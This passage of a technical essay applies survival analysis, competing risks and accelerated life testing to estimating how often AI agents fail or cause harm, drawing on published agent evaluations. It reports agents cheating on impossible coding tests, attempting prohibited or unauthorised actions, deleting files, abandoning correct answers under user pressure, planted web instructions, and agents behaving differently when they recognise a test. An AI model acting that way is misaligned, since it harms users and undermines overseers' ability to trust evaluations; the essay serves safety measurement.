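The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may share a server fault or make nearly identical random choices. Their results then agree more often, which imitates a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem unless a fault persists from one batch to the next. It would take a residual correlation of at least 0.57 to bring one of the five older models to a constant hazard. That is large, but the data don't exclude it, because the measured excess correlation within batches for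 this group was 0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82.

Comparing the curves also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. If it varies more or less among METR's long tasks, the distance between the curves changes for reasons unrelated to the hazard. The result could also be distorted if researchers reran hard tasks more often than easy ones.

The hardest assumption to test is that a 30-minute task resembles the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for a human, and we can't infer from it how the hazard changes while the agent works. Researchers could settle this question by cutting the same tasks off at several points and running each version many times. They could also plant errors partway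 through to see whether the agent recovers. Until they do, an estimate of a falling or rising hazard is not a safe basis for deciding how long to let an agent work without a break.

### From failed tasks to catastrophes

These curves measure task completion, not catastrophes. METR's scoring programs check whether the finished work meets the requirements, so an agent that gives up without touching anything fails, while one that deletes the customer's backups as it fixes a bug may well pass. The tests also differ from real work in that failing them harms nobody, and Kwa and colleagues list other differences, including the absence of other agents and lax limits on resources.

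Suppose the hypothetical agent has a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard, and each of its million daily tasks is 23 minutes long. It will fail about 10,000 tasks a day, or about 3.65 million a year. Even if catastrophes occurred only in failed tasks, fewer than one in 3.65 million failures could be catastrophic if the rate is to stay below one catastrophe a year. A time-horizon curve does not show what proportion of failures are catastrophic.

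A longer horizon does not imply a lower risk of catastrophe, because ordinary failures are a competing risk that can end a run before the agent reaches a dangerous step. For example, an agent might attempt ten-hour tasks, stop at the first ordinary failure, and have a small, constant hazard of catastrophe per human-hour. It would complete an average of 1.4 human-hours of work per attempt with a one-hour horizon, and 8.8 with a 27-hour horizon. The agent with the longer horizon would therefore cause about six times as many catastrophes per attempted task, even though its hazard per hour is the same. Real agents often continue after an error, so the true factor could be smaller, or the errors themselves could become the main source of danger.

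Human time is also a doubtful unit of exposure for catastrophes, since a person needs only a few seconds to type a command that erases a database. Counting the actions that could do damage, such as payments, deletions and permission changes, would be better.

Plotting the risk of catastrophe against task length would therefore require a different record of each run. In successful and failed runs alike, evaluators would have to grade the worst event on a severity scale fixed in advance and note how many risky actions the agent had taken when it happened. They would also have to record whether the agent completed the task, failed it, ran out of budget or was stopped by an operator. The record would need to include the tools, permissions and safeguards in place, and whether a harmless event in the sandbox would have been irreversible outside it. Recording the task and the batch would help an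 analyst distinguish dangerous tasks from an agent that is slightly dangerous on all of them.

The survival function would then give the probability that no event above a chosen severity occurs within a given number of risky actions. For catastrophes, it would probably be a flat line at 100%, since a typical evaluation of 228 tasks with eight runs each has only about 1,800 runs. If none ended in catastrophe and all were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the catastrophe rate at about 1 in 600 runs, or up to 1,600 catastrophes a day for the hypothetical agent. If repeated runs of a task always agreed, the evaluation would amount to only 228 independent runs, and the upper limit would be 1 in 76.

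## Step-by-step records of agent runs

Unlike a final pass or fail mark, a log of every step shows when a run went wrong. If 1,000 runs begin and 20 fail at the first step, the hazard at that step is 2%. If 900 of the others go on to a second step and nine fail there, the hazard at that step is 1%. The log can also record the circumstances of each step, such as the tools available or an error message the agent has just received, so that an analyst can estimate how much each circumstance raises or lowers the hazard.

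More detailed logs add little if nothing has failed. If the 1,800 clean runs of a typical evaluation were divided into 50 steps each, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate would still be 1 in 600 runs, because the limit per step would be 50 times lower but each run would have 50 steps. Step logs help with failures that are common enough to count, so the studies below cover events much milder than catastrophes.

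### Regression on single steps

Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explain how to estimate such hazards. The analyst gives each run one row for every step it began, and marks the row 1 if the run failed at that step and 0 if it didn't. A run that fails at step 3 has the marks 0, 0, 1. One that is still going when observation ends after step 4 has 0, 0, 0, 0. A logistic regression then predicts the marks:

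ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard at step t, and α_t is a baseline that can vary by step. The x's are covariates (recorded circumstances that may affect the hazard), and the β's measure their effects.

Standard software can fit this model because the probability of a run's record is a product with one factor per row. For the run that failed at step 3, it is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃. This holds even if the steps of a run aren't independent, because each hazard is conditional on surviving the earlier steps. If runs influence one another, the estimates are less certain than they would be with the same number of rows from independent runs.

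The best-known alternative is the Cox model, proposed in 1972. It sets h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) and leaves the baseline hazard h₀(t) unspecified. At each failure, the probability that this run was the one to fail is its value of exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …) divided by the sum of those values over all runs still going just before the failure. The baseline cancels out, so the analyst can estimate the β's without it. The model assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. Suresh and colleagues note that the logistic model approaches the Cox model as the steps get shorter. The logistic version usually suits agents better, because many runs fail at the same numbered step and the Cox model needs an approximation to handle such ties.

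Neither model reaches past the end of the data by itself. A test of 20 steps provides no estimate of α for step 21.

### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applied the logistic model to 84,540 runs of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the agent could keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end or claim a reward of 1, which ended the run and counted as the event.

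The experiment covered eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, under 64 combinations of conditions. Some agents saw what other agents chose. An agent's instructions could assign it an age and a degree of craving for sweets. Agents also had a tool for asking themselves questions, and using it was either required or optional.

Overall, 17.6% of agents claimed early, and 6.2% did so at the first opportunity. Since most agents never claimed, the Kaplan–Meier curve has no median. The study instead reports the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to the last step. This is the average number of steps an agent waited, counting those that never claimed as lasting until the end. It was 16.47 steps, apparently out of a maximum of 19. (With a maximum of 20, the figure would imply that every early claim came at the very first step.)

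*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of nearly the same experiment on only one of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table compares the odds ratios from the two studies. An odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies h/(1 − h), where h is the hazard. When h is small, this is almost the same as multiplying h itself.

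| Condition | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona instead of adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior persona instead of adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Self-questioning required instead of optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Other agents' choices hidden instead of visible | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 8.65 would raise a hazard of 0.5% per step to 4.2%, and the chance of an early claim over 20 steps from 10% to 57%. Manakina and colleagues had expected required self-questioning to reduce early claims, but it increased them in both studies.

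Seeing other agents' choices had a clear effect in Gemini, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when all eight models were pooled, so pooling can hide an effect that matters for one model. The models also differed in when they claimed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, Gemini and DeepSeek claimed mostly at the start, and Llama and Devstral had both early and late peaks. The pooled regression can't represent these differences because it gives every model the same baseline pattern and only shifts it up or down. A developer who used these odds ratios to forecast a new model's behaviour could be wrong by a large factor.

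The instructions also caused much of the failure the experiment measured. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly all agents waited to the end. The rules allowed an agent to claim at any time, so an early claim was a poor choice but did not breach the agent's limits.

### Time to the first inconsistent answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied how long a model sticks to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. After a model answered a question correctly, they challenged it up to eight times, with prompts such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. They defined the event as the first wrong answer and censored conversations that had none after eight rounds. The data covered nine models and 36,951 turns.

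The main covariates used numerical representations of the text to measure how far the user's messages had moved in meaning. One was the distance between a message and the one before it, and another was the sum of those distances so far. A large distance between consecutive messages was associated with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, the Cox model estimated that each additional unit of this distance multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. A larger sum was associated with a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as the language model adapting to the conversation.

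The second finding is doubtful. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with nearly eight for low-risk conversations, which suggests the opposite. Even the first finding may partly reflect the kind of challenge. The challenges came from eight templates, so the distance between two messages depends mostly on which template followed which.

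The effect of abrupt change also varied over the conversation, whereas the Cox model assumes it is constant. Li and colleagues therefore preferred accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. The mean squared error of the predicted survival probabilities was about 0.18 for these models and 0.34 for the Cox model. Some of the errors for the final round were almost zero, which is suspicious because these models used summaries of each whole conversation, and a summary such as total change can reveal how long the conversation lasted.

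Li and colleagues turned one of the models into a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns,

1 − S(t + 2)/S(t),

and raises an alert when it passes a threshold. In 140 test conversations, it gave a warning before the wrong answer in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the others. If it relied on the same summaries, it would do worse on live conversations, where the later turns haven't happened yet.

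Even at the reported accuracy, such a monitor would be hard to use for rare failures. In the test, 88 of the 140 conversations failed, so most alerts were correct. If one task in 10,000 failed, only about one in 2,500 flagged tasks would be a real failure. The hypothetical agent would then have about 190,000 flagged tasks a day, 76 of them real failures.

### When a failure begins

Logs often record a failure long after the mistake that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the failures in 95 runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each one. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those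 cases no agent acted on that evidence.

A hazard that rises late in a run could therefore reflect errors made much earlier. If so, interrupting the agent every 50 steps and letting it continue from the same notes would not help, because the error would remain after the break. Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their data cannot show how often similar errors occur in runs that succeed. A human had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the origin earlier in 37 of them. Both could be right, because the decisive mistake may have been a later step at which the run could still have been saved.

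Wang and colleagues also searched the raw logs of 58 runs by one system. In 26 of them, a content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. The original dataset recorded these runs as agent failures, usually by an agent other than the one shut down. Anyone estimating an agent's hazard from that dataset would need to count these shutdowns separately from agent failures.

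### Runs that end in other ways

In Bouke's model of agent failure, a run can end in three ways. The agent may complete the task within its permissions, stop safely by declaring the task impossible or asking a human for help, or produce an effect outside the scope its operator approved. These are competing risks, since each prevents the others. A blocked attempt to exceed the scope does not end the run. A run that uses up its permitted attempts is censored.

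Treating completed runs as ordinary censored ones overstates the risk of harm, because a finished run can do no more harm. The resulting estimate is the proportion of runs that would cause harm if no run could end in any other way. The same problem arises when hospital patients are censored when they go home.

Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) show in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* how large the difference can be. They followed 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder, of whom 120 developed a blood cancer and 199 died without one. Treating those deaths as ordinary censoring gave a 47.8% risk of blood cancer by age 40, while treating them as a competing risk gave 31.8%. In a second group of 305 breast cancer patients, only 25 died of other causes, and the two methods gave similar 15-year risks of dying of breast cancer, 18.6% and 17.6%.

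The correct figure is called the cumulative incidence. For each attempt, the analyst multiplies the proportion of runs that reach it by the share of those that cause harm on it, and then adds up the results. If e_t is the hazard of harm at attempt t and h_t is the hazard of ending in any way, the probability of harm within K attempts is

F(K) = e₁ + (1 − h₁)e₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)e₃ + … ,

with K terms in all.

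### How many attempts to allow

If the hazards are constant, a run reaches attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The sum is then a geometric series:

F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K].

As K grows, F(K) approaches e/h, the share of all endings that are harmful. Suppose that on each attempt the agent completes its task with probability 0.05, causes harm with probability 0.001, and never stops safely, so h is 0.051. The table compares the true probability of harm with the result of treating completed runs as censored.

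| Attempts allowed | Completions treated as censoring | Competing risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% |

The same formula gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the probability of harm within a tolerance ε. Setting F(K) no higher than ε and solving for K gives

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h).

If the tolerance ε is at least e/h, the operator needs no limit. With a tolerance of 1%, the example gives ln(0.49)/ln(0.949), or about 13.6, so the operator can allow 13 attempts. Treating completions as censoring would give a limit of 10.

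Safe stopping can matter as much as a limit on attempts. If the agent in the example also stopped safely with probability 0.05 on each attempt, the chance of harm would stay just below 1% however many attempts it had. If the task were impossible and the agent never stopped, harm would eventually be certain. Bouke cites a result from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. GPT-5's cheating rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9% when it could refer a task to a human. Bouke cautions that this option may have made the model less inclined to cheat, as well as giving it another way to end the run. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) examines quitting by adding it to the actions available to agents in 144 high-stakes scenarios.

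Even a single attempt carries a risk of e, so limiting attempts can cut the risk by at most a factor of 1/h, or about 20 in the example. If each of the hypothetical agent's million daily tasks had these hazards, a limit of 13 attempts would still allow about 9,700 harmful events a day, and a limit of one would allow 1,000.

### Why a hazard may not carry over to another budget

Bouke warns against measuring the hazards with ten attempts and then using the formula to calculate the risk with 50, because an agent's behaviour may depend on how many attempts it has left.

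Suppose an agent knows how many attempts it is allowed and takes more risk on the last one. It completes the task with probability 0.05 on each attempt, and its hazard of harm is 0.0001 per attempt until the last, when it rises to 0.01. With a limit of ten attempts, it causes harm in 0.7% of runs. An analyst who fitted a constant hazard to those runs would predict harm in 1.6% of runs with a limit of 50. The true figure is 0.26%, because most runs would finish before the last attempt.

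Differences between tasks can produce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose 90% of tasks have the hazards of the earlier example, while the other 10% are impossible and carry a hazard of harm of 0.01 per attempt. A constant-hazard model fitted to runs limited to ten attempts predicts harm in 4.5% of runs if the limit is removed. The true figure is 12%, because impossible tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going. Through this frailty effect, the average hazard of harm rises with each attempt, although the hazard within each task stays constant.

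There is some evidence that impossible tasks are more dangerous. Bouke calculates from one developer's figures on an evaluation of 898 tasks that agents coordinated without authorisation about 47 times as often, per task, on tasks no model had ever solved as on the rest. But agents probably make more attempts at tasks they can't solve, so the hazard per attempt may differ by much less.

A measured hazard also depends on the agent's environment. Bouke splits e into the probability a that the agent tries to exceed its scope on an attempt and the probability b that the environment lets it succeed, so that e = ab. In one evaluation Bouke cites, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. An operator with looser permissions could see far more harm from the same agent. The value of a also depends on the environment, since being blocked may change what the agent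 tries next.

### What evaluations record

To estimate these quantities, a log needs one row per attempt. Each row should record how the attempt ended, whether the agent tried to exceed its scope, whether the environment blocked it, and whether the agent tried to stop. Evaluators should also define an attempt in advance and state the limit and whether the agent knew it. Pan and colleagues would also record the system's configuration, tools used, permissions and any human intervention.

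Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agent safety, published between January 2025 and September 2026, against requirements of this kind.

| What the evaluation did | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Recorded an effect outside the approved scope or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Did both | 20 |
| Failed to separate running out of budget from other failures | 79 |
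| Did not say whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |
| Released records of individual steps, at least in part | 26 |

None of the evaluations published everything needed to estimate all the competing hazards. They measured attempts in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of elapsed time, so even published hazards would often not be comparable. The 87 evaluations in the first row cover two kinds of outcome, and only some of them are about effects outside the agent's scope.

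The exact counts are uncertain. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first reader on the unit of attempt only half the time. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original sources, including all those that seemed to have released step records. Counting every partial or unclear answer as a yes would raise the number that treated safe stopping as an outcome from 26 to 38, but no evaluation would meet all the requirements even then. The closest was a study of 840 runs that released every step, recorded prohibited actions whether they succeeded or were blocked, and separated running out of budget from failure, but had no category for an agent that stopped safely.

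## Accelerated tests: raising the stress and extrapolating back

When a product is too reliable to fail during an ordinary test, engineers often make the test harsher. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose makers have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. The makers can run the components at a higher temperature or voltage than normal, record how soon they fail, and estimate how long they would last in orbit. A similar test could help with AI agents, whose catastrophes are too rare to count under normal conditions. It would work only if some stress causes the same catastrophes that would eventually happen in normal use, but sooner.

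### How an accelerated life test works

Engineers divide a sample of units among several stress levels and record when each unit fails or leaves the test. They fit a life distribution at each level, then fit a law relating stress to lifetime and extrapolate it to the stress of normal use. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers wanted to know how many electronic devices would fail within 30,000 hours at 10 °C.

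| Temperature | Units tested | Units failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C (normal use) | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The 30 units at the normal temperature show only that, at 95% confidence, no more than about 10% of such devices would fail in a test of that length. Enough of the hotter units failed to show how life changes with temperature, and extrapolating the fitted law gives an estimate of life at 10 °C.

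The simplest models assume that stress speeds up time and changes nothing else. If A is the acceleration factor, the ratio of life in normal use to life under the test stress, then

S_test(t) = S_use(At).

A unit is as likely to survive 1,000 hours of the test as 1,000A hours of normal use. The stress multiplies the hazard by A if the hazard is constant, and by A^κ if lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape κ. A tenfold rise in the hazard therefore shortens life by a factor of 10 if κ is 1, but by a factor of 100 if κ is 0.5.

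Showing that the hypothetical agent fails catastrophically less than once a year takes 1.1 billion failure-free tasks under normal conditions. If its hazard is constant, 100,000 failure-free tasks under stress would be enough, provided the stress had an acceleration factor of about 11,000.

### Two laws that link stress to life

The Arrhenius law describes how heat speeds up a chemical reaction. The reaction rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat. If failure comes from one such reaction, the acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates:

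A = exp[11,605 E (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

with E in electronvolts (eV). Suppose a component works at 55 °C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The difference between the two reciprocals, times 11,605, is 6.218. If E is 0.7 eV, A is exp(0.7 × 6.218), or about 78. If E is 0.6 eV, A is only about 42.

A thousand hours in the oven therefore equals nearly nine years of use under the first value and less than five under the second. The next table shows the median life at other temperatures under each value if the median at 125 °C is 1,000 hours.

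| Temperature | Median life, E = 0.7 eV | Median life, E = 0.6 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 105 °C | 2,900 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 85 °C | 9,800 hours | 7,100 hours |
| 55 °C | 78,000 hours | 42,000 hours |

Engineers can estimate E by testing at several temperatures, but they need precise results. To tell the two values apart, tests at 105 °C and 125 °C would have to detect a difference of about 17% in median life, even though the two values give forecasts for normal use that differ by 86%.

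For voltage, pressure and similar stresses, engineers often use the inverse power law:

A = (V_test/V_use)^n.

Escobar and Meeker call this law empirical because engineers adopted it after finding that it often fits, not because theory requires it. They apply it to a test of generator insulation that used 15 electrodes at each of five voltage stresses, from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre. After 6,480 hours, all 15 had failed at the highest stress and none at the lowest. The estimated exponent n was 9, which gives an acceleration factor of 23 between the normal stress of 120 volts per millimetre and the lowest test stress. The factor would be 11 with an exponent of 7 and 46 with an exponent of 11.

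### Tests that only look for weaknesses

Despite its name, highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is meant to find and fix weaknesses in a design. Engineers shake, heat and cool a product until something breaks, find the cause, and change the design if the same failure could happen in use. HALT does not produce a failure rate for normal use, and because the design changes, the data describe a version that customers will never receive. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky, at the least, to use such data to predict normal life. They also cite a company that spent heavily to remove a failure that only the harsh test could cause.

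Most stress tests of AI agents resemble HALT. When testers plant malicious instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the developer learns of a weakness to fix. The number of successful attacks is little help in estimating how long the agent would run on ordinary web pages before failing, unless the testers also know how often ordinary pages contain such instructions and how the agent's response varies with their strength.

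### How the extrapolation goes wrong

Extending the law to normal use requires more justification than a good fit at high stress. Escobar and Meeker accept two kinds: knowledge of the physics or chemistry of the failure, and long experience with similar products under similar stresses. They cite the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable but much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". The factor of 78 in the temperature example is well above 10. For the hypothetical agent, the failure-free test gave an upper limit of 30 catastrophes a day, which a factor of 10 would lower to three.

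The most serious danger is that high stress causes a different kind of failure. Escobar and Meeker describe electromagnet insulation meant for use at 50 kilovolts per millimetre, which engineers tested at five levels from 100 to 361. Lifetimes followed the inverse power law at the four lower levels but not at the highest. The insulation engineers suspected that heat, which did not matter at the lower levels, had built up at the highest, and the analysts left those results out. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest combination of temperature and current. Engineers first included those results and calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

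High stress can also hide a failure that matters in normal use. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in one of every 100 tasks when many of its tools are faulty. In 99% of these cases it mishandled an error message, and such deletions would be 1,000 times rarer with normal tools. In the other 1% it misread an ambiguous request, and such requests are just as common in normal use. An analyst who divides the total by 1,000 will predict one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 tasks. The true figure is one per 9,100, because misread requests cause most of the deletions once the tools work properly.

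Even with a single kind of failure, the estimate can depend mostly on the law chosen to relate stress to life. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of springs that ended after five million cycles. The estimated time for 10% of springs to fail under a particular compression was 900 million cycles if life depended on the logarithm of the compression, but 84 million if it depended on the compression itself. Both the data and the engineers' experience with similar springs favoured the logarithm, though the data did not rule out the alternative. Developers of AI agents have no comparable experience with catastrophes to help them choose a law.

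### Stress for AI systems

Hong and colleagues adapt accelerated testing to AI in three ways. They leave out heat and voltage, which do not apply to software, and accelerated ageing, because software usually does not age.

| What testers increase | Examples |
|---|---|
| Use rate | Driving an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20 |
| Difficulty of the inputs | Showing identical twins to a face-recognition system; adding noise to images |
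| Harshness of the environment | Operating the system in situations outside its training data |

For agents, Pan and colleagues add corrupted memory, content containing traps, tools the agent isn't allowed to use, and injected crashes or wrong values. Hong and colleagues note that someone still has to model the acceleration factor and relate the results to normal use.

Pan and colleagues summarise an accelerated test of an image classifier that Zakaria Faddi and colleagues published in 2025. Faddi's team trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, then altered the images with two attack methods that make small changes to pixels to cause errors. The stress was the size of the changes and the mix of attacks, and a failure was a misclassified image in an altered batch. The team counted failures as they retrained the network and fitted software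 engineering models of how testers find defects over time. The models fit better when they included the size of the changes, the mix of attacks and the network's learning rate. Accuracy could fall and then recover as training adapted to the attacks.

The result is a record of how robustness changed, and Pan and colleagues do not present it as a forecast of errors on unaltered photographs. Researchers could easily test such a forecast for classifiers by extending the fitted curve to a change of size zero and comparing it with the measured error rate. This works because classifier errors on unaltered photographs are common enough to count, but the same test is impossible for catastrophes too rare to observe.

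Pan and colleagues also describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into an autonomous car's systems for detecting objects and finding its position. Models that treated these systems as independent fitted the results poorly, because an error in one system raised the error rate in others. If faults spread through an agent's tools and memory in the same way, its failure rate could rise much faster than the number of injected faults.

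### Fault injection in agents

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between agents and their tools that could corrupt, delay or block the tools' replies. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP software projects. Of these discussions, 14,829 described failures. About 91% of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the mix, and wrong replies with no warning made up 19%.

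The experiment covered two sizes of an open-weight model, three software frameworks for running agents and 25 tasks, with three repeats of each combination. That gave 450 runs without the program, 450 with the program passing replies on unchanged, and 450 with it set to introduce faults. Passing replies on unchanged had no detectable effect. With the program set to introduce faults, the average task-completion score, as judged by another model, fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. No fault occurred in 55 of these 450 runs, and excluding them makes the fall 67%.

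The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than the one with 20 billion, and the choice of framework seemed to matter more than model size. AgentChaos, another fault-injection study, by Pan and colleagues, similarly found that reliability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. An acceleration factor measured for one agent may therefore not apply to the same model in different software.

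These results can't be extrapolated to normal use because the experiment had only one level of stress above zero, and because the mix of faults reflects which problems people report rather than how often they occur per tool call. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile because public reports overrepresent persistent, reproducible faults.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varied both the wording of instructions and the rate of tool faults, using older models on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling customer complaints. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Each level had 160 runs, so failures rose from 5 to 19, a factor of 3.8. With so few failures, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 10, even if all the runs were independent.

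The three levels of rewording also differ in kind. The middle level replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements, while the highest adds new kinds of difficulty. Fitting a law to these levels would be like fitting one to a test that used heat at one level and heat with vibration at the next.

The test used two levels of tool faults, none and roughly 20% of calls. The simpler of two agent designs had a success rate 7.5 percentage points lower at the higher level. If 1% of calls fail, the loss would be about 0.4 points if it is proportional to the fault rate, or about 0.02 points if it is proportional to the square of the fault rate. These forecasts differ by a factor of 20, and two fault levels are too few to determine which is right.

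Other researchers inject faults elsewhere, for example in the messages that agents send one another (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). But Gupta and Iannillo and colleagues measured how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm they did. More tool faults could cause more failed tasks but fewer catastrophes, because an agent whose database connection fails will probably not finish its task but can't delete the database either.

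### Does software have a stress scale?

Littlewood and Strigini raised a more basic objection in 1993, that software fails on specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee, not because some identifiable stress becomes too high. A program that mishandles 29 February works correctly on 28 February, with no gradual weakening before the failure. They also pointed out that nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment places on software.

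Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make a related argument about image models. Accelerated testing requires engineers to understand why a product fails, but an image model probably has many interacting causes of failure, and the tests used to find them have gaps. If every test photograph of an animal is well lit, making the photographs harder in other ways will not show that the model fails in the dark.

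The objection is strongest for individual failures. Each task either triggers a failure or doesn't, but the proportion of tasks that do can still rise with stress, as it did in Gupta's experiment. That proportion may follow a simple law, like the straight line that Pernice and Aranguri extended from their blended models to the original one. Their experiment was in effect an accelerated test in which the stress was the less safe model's share of the blend.

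But a stress can accelerate only the failures whose causes it affects. Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves only from 2032 would pass an earlier test no matter how many tool faults the test included. A developer who proposes a stress variable therefore needs to explain which catastrophes they expect it to accelerate, and why.

### Running the agent faster

Raising the use rate seems to avoid the problem, because it requires no law linking stress to life. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates, 14, as long as the number of loads to failure doesn't depend on the rate.

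For agents, this shortens the test but doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. At ten times the planned volume, the hypothetical developer could complete the 1.1 billion tasks in 110 days instead of three years, but would still have to run and check all of them.

The assumption that speed doesn't matter can also fail. Escobar and Meeker note that a toaster needs to cool between uses, or heat will build up and change the number of cycles it lasts. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Agents have similar problems. Many online services limit how many requests a program can make in a given time, so they would refuse more requests in a faster test. In Gupta's experiment, such rate limits reduced success more than any other type of fault tested, to 2.5 percentage points below the level under a mixture of faults.

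A fast test can also miss failures that take time to develop, such as those after a password expires or a colleague changes a file overnight. When the work is split among many copies, no copy builds up as much memory as a long-running agent. If the hazard rises as an agent works, testing fresh copies will make the agent look much safer than it is.

Developers can check for an effect of speed by running the agent at two or more rates. Escobar and Meeker give a formula for this:

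A = (test rate/normal rate)^p.

If speed doesn't change the risk per task, p is 1. If running an agent ten times as fast makes its first failure come 20 times sooner, p is about 1.3 and, if the hazard is constant, each task is twice as risky. This check relies on observed failures, so in practice it would have to use events milder than catastrophes.

### Checking the law at a milder level

A proposed stress variable should pass a simple check before anyone relies on it. The developer fits the law relating failure rate to stress using high-stress tests, uses it to predict the failure rate at a milder level, and only then runs the test at that level. For example, the stress variable could be the share of an agent's tool calls that return wrong data in a sandbox, where evaluators count the simulated catastrophes.

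| Tool calls with wrong data | Catastrophes per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 40% | 160 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 10 |

Halving the fault rate cuts the catastrophe rate to a quarter, so the catastrophe rate is proportional to the square of the fault rate. If 0.1% of calls return wrong data in normal use, this relationship predicts one catastrophe per ten million tasks, or one every ten days for the deployed agent. At a fault rate of 1%, it predicts ten catastrophes per million tasks, a prediction the developer can test.

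Suppose the agent also causes one catastrophe per 100,000 tasks for reasons unrelated to tool faults. At a fault rate of 10%, these extra catastrophes would raise the expected count only from 10 to 10.1 per 10,000 tasks, which nobody would notice. At 1%, they would double the expected count from 10 to 20 per million, so a test of a million tasks would probably reveal them. In normal use, there would be ten of them a day, about 100 times the forecast.

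Passing the check doesn't rule out a substantial risk from causes other than tool faults. If the test at 1% produced the ten catastrophes predicted, the true rate could be as high as 17 per million at 95% confidence. Up to seven of those 17 could be unrelated to tool faults, and these would continue in normal use at up to seven a day. Showing that they happen no more than once every ten days would take about 30 million failure-free tasks without added stress. An accelerated test can estimate the part of the risk that depends on the chosen stress, but the rest still has to be limited by other means.

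Escobar and Meeker similarly warn that test data for physical products usually have little power to detect any but the most serious errors in a law, and typically provide no useful information about errors near the conditions of normal use. They recommend varying the uncertain assumptions to see how much the forecast changes. For the agent, this would include trying other laws and adding a constant background rate.

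### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may notice signs of a test and behave differently, whereas a circuit board fails at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a human version of this problem in image collections, where people pose differently when they know they are being photographed. Harsh tests may be especially easy to recognise, since few real workplaces have tools that return wrong data 40% of the time.

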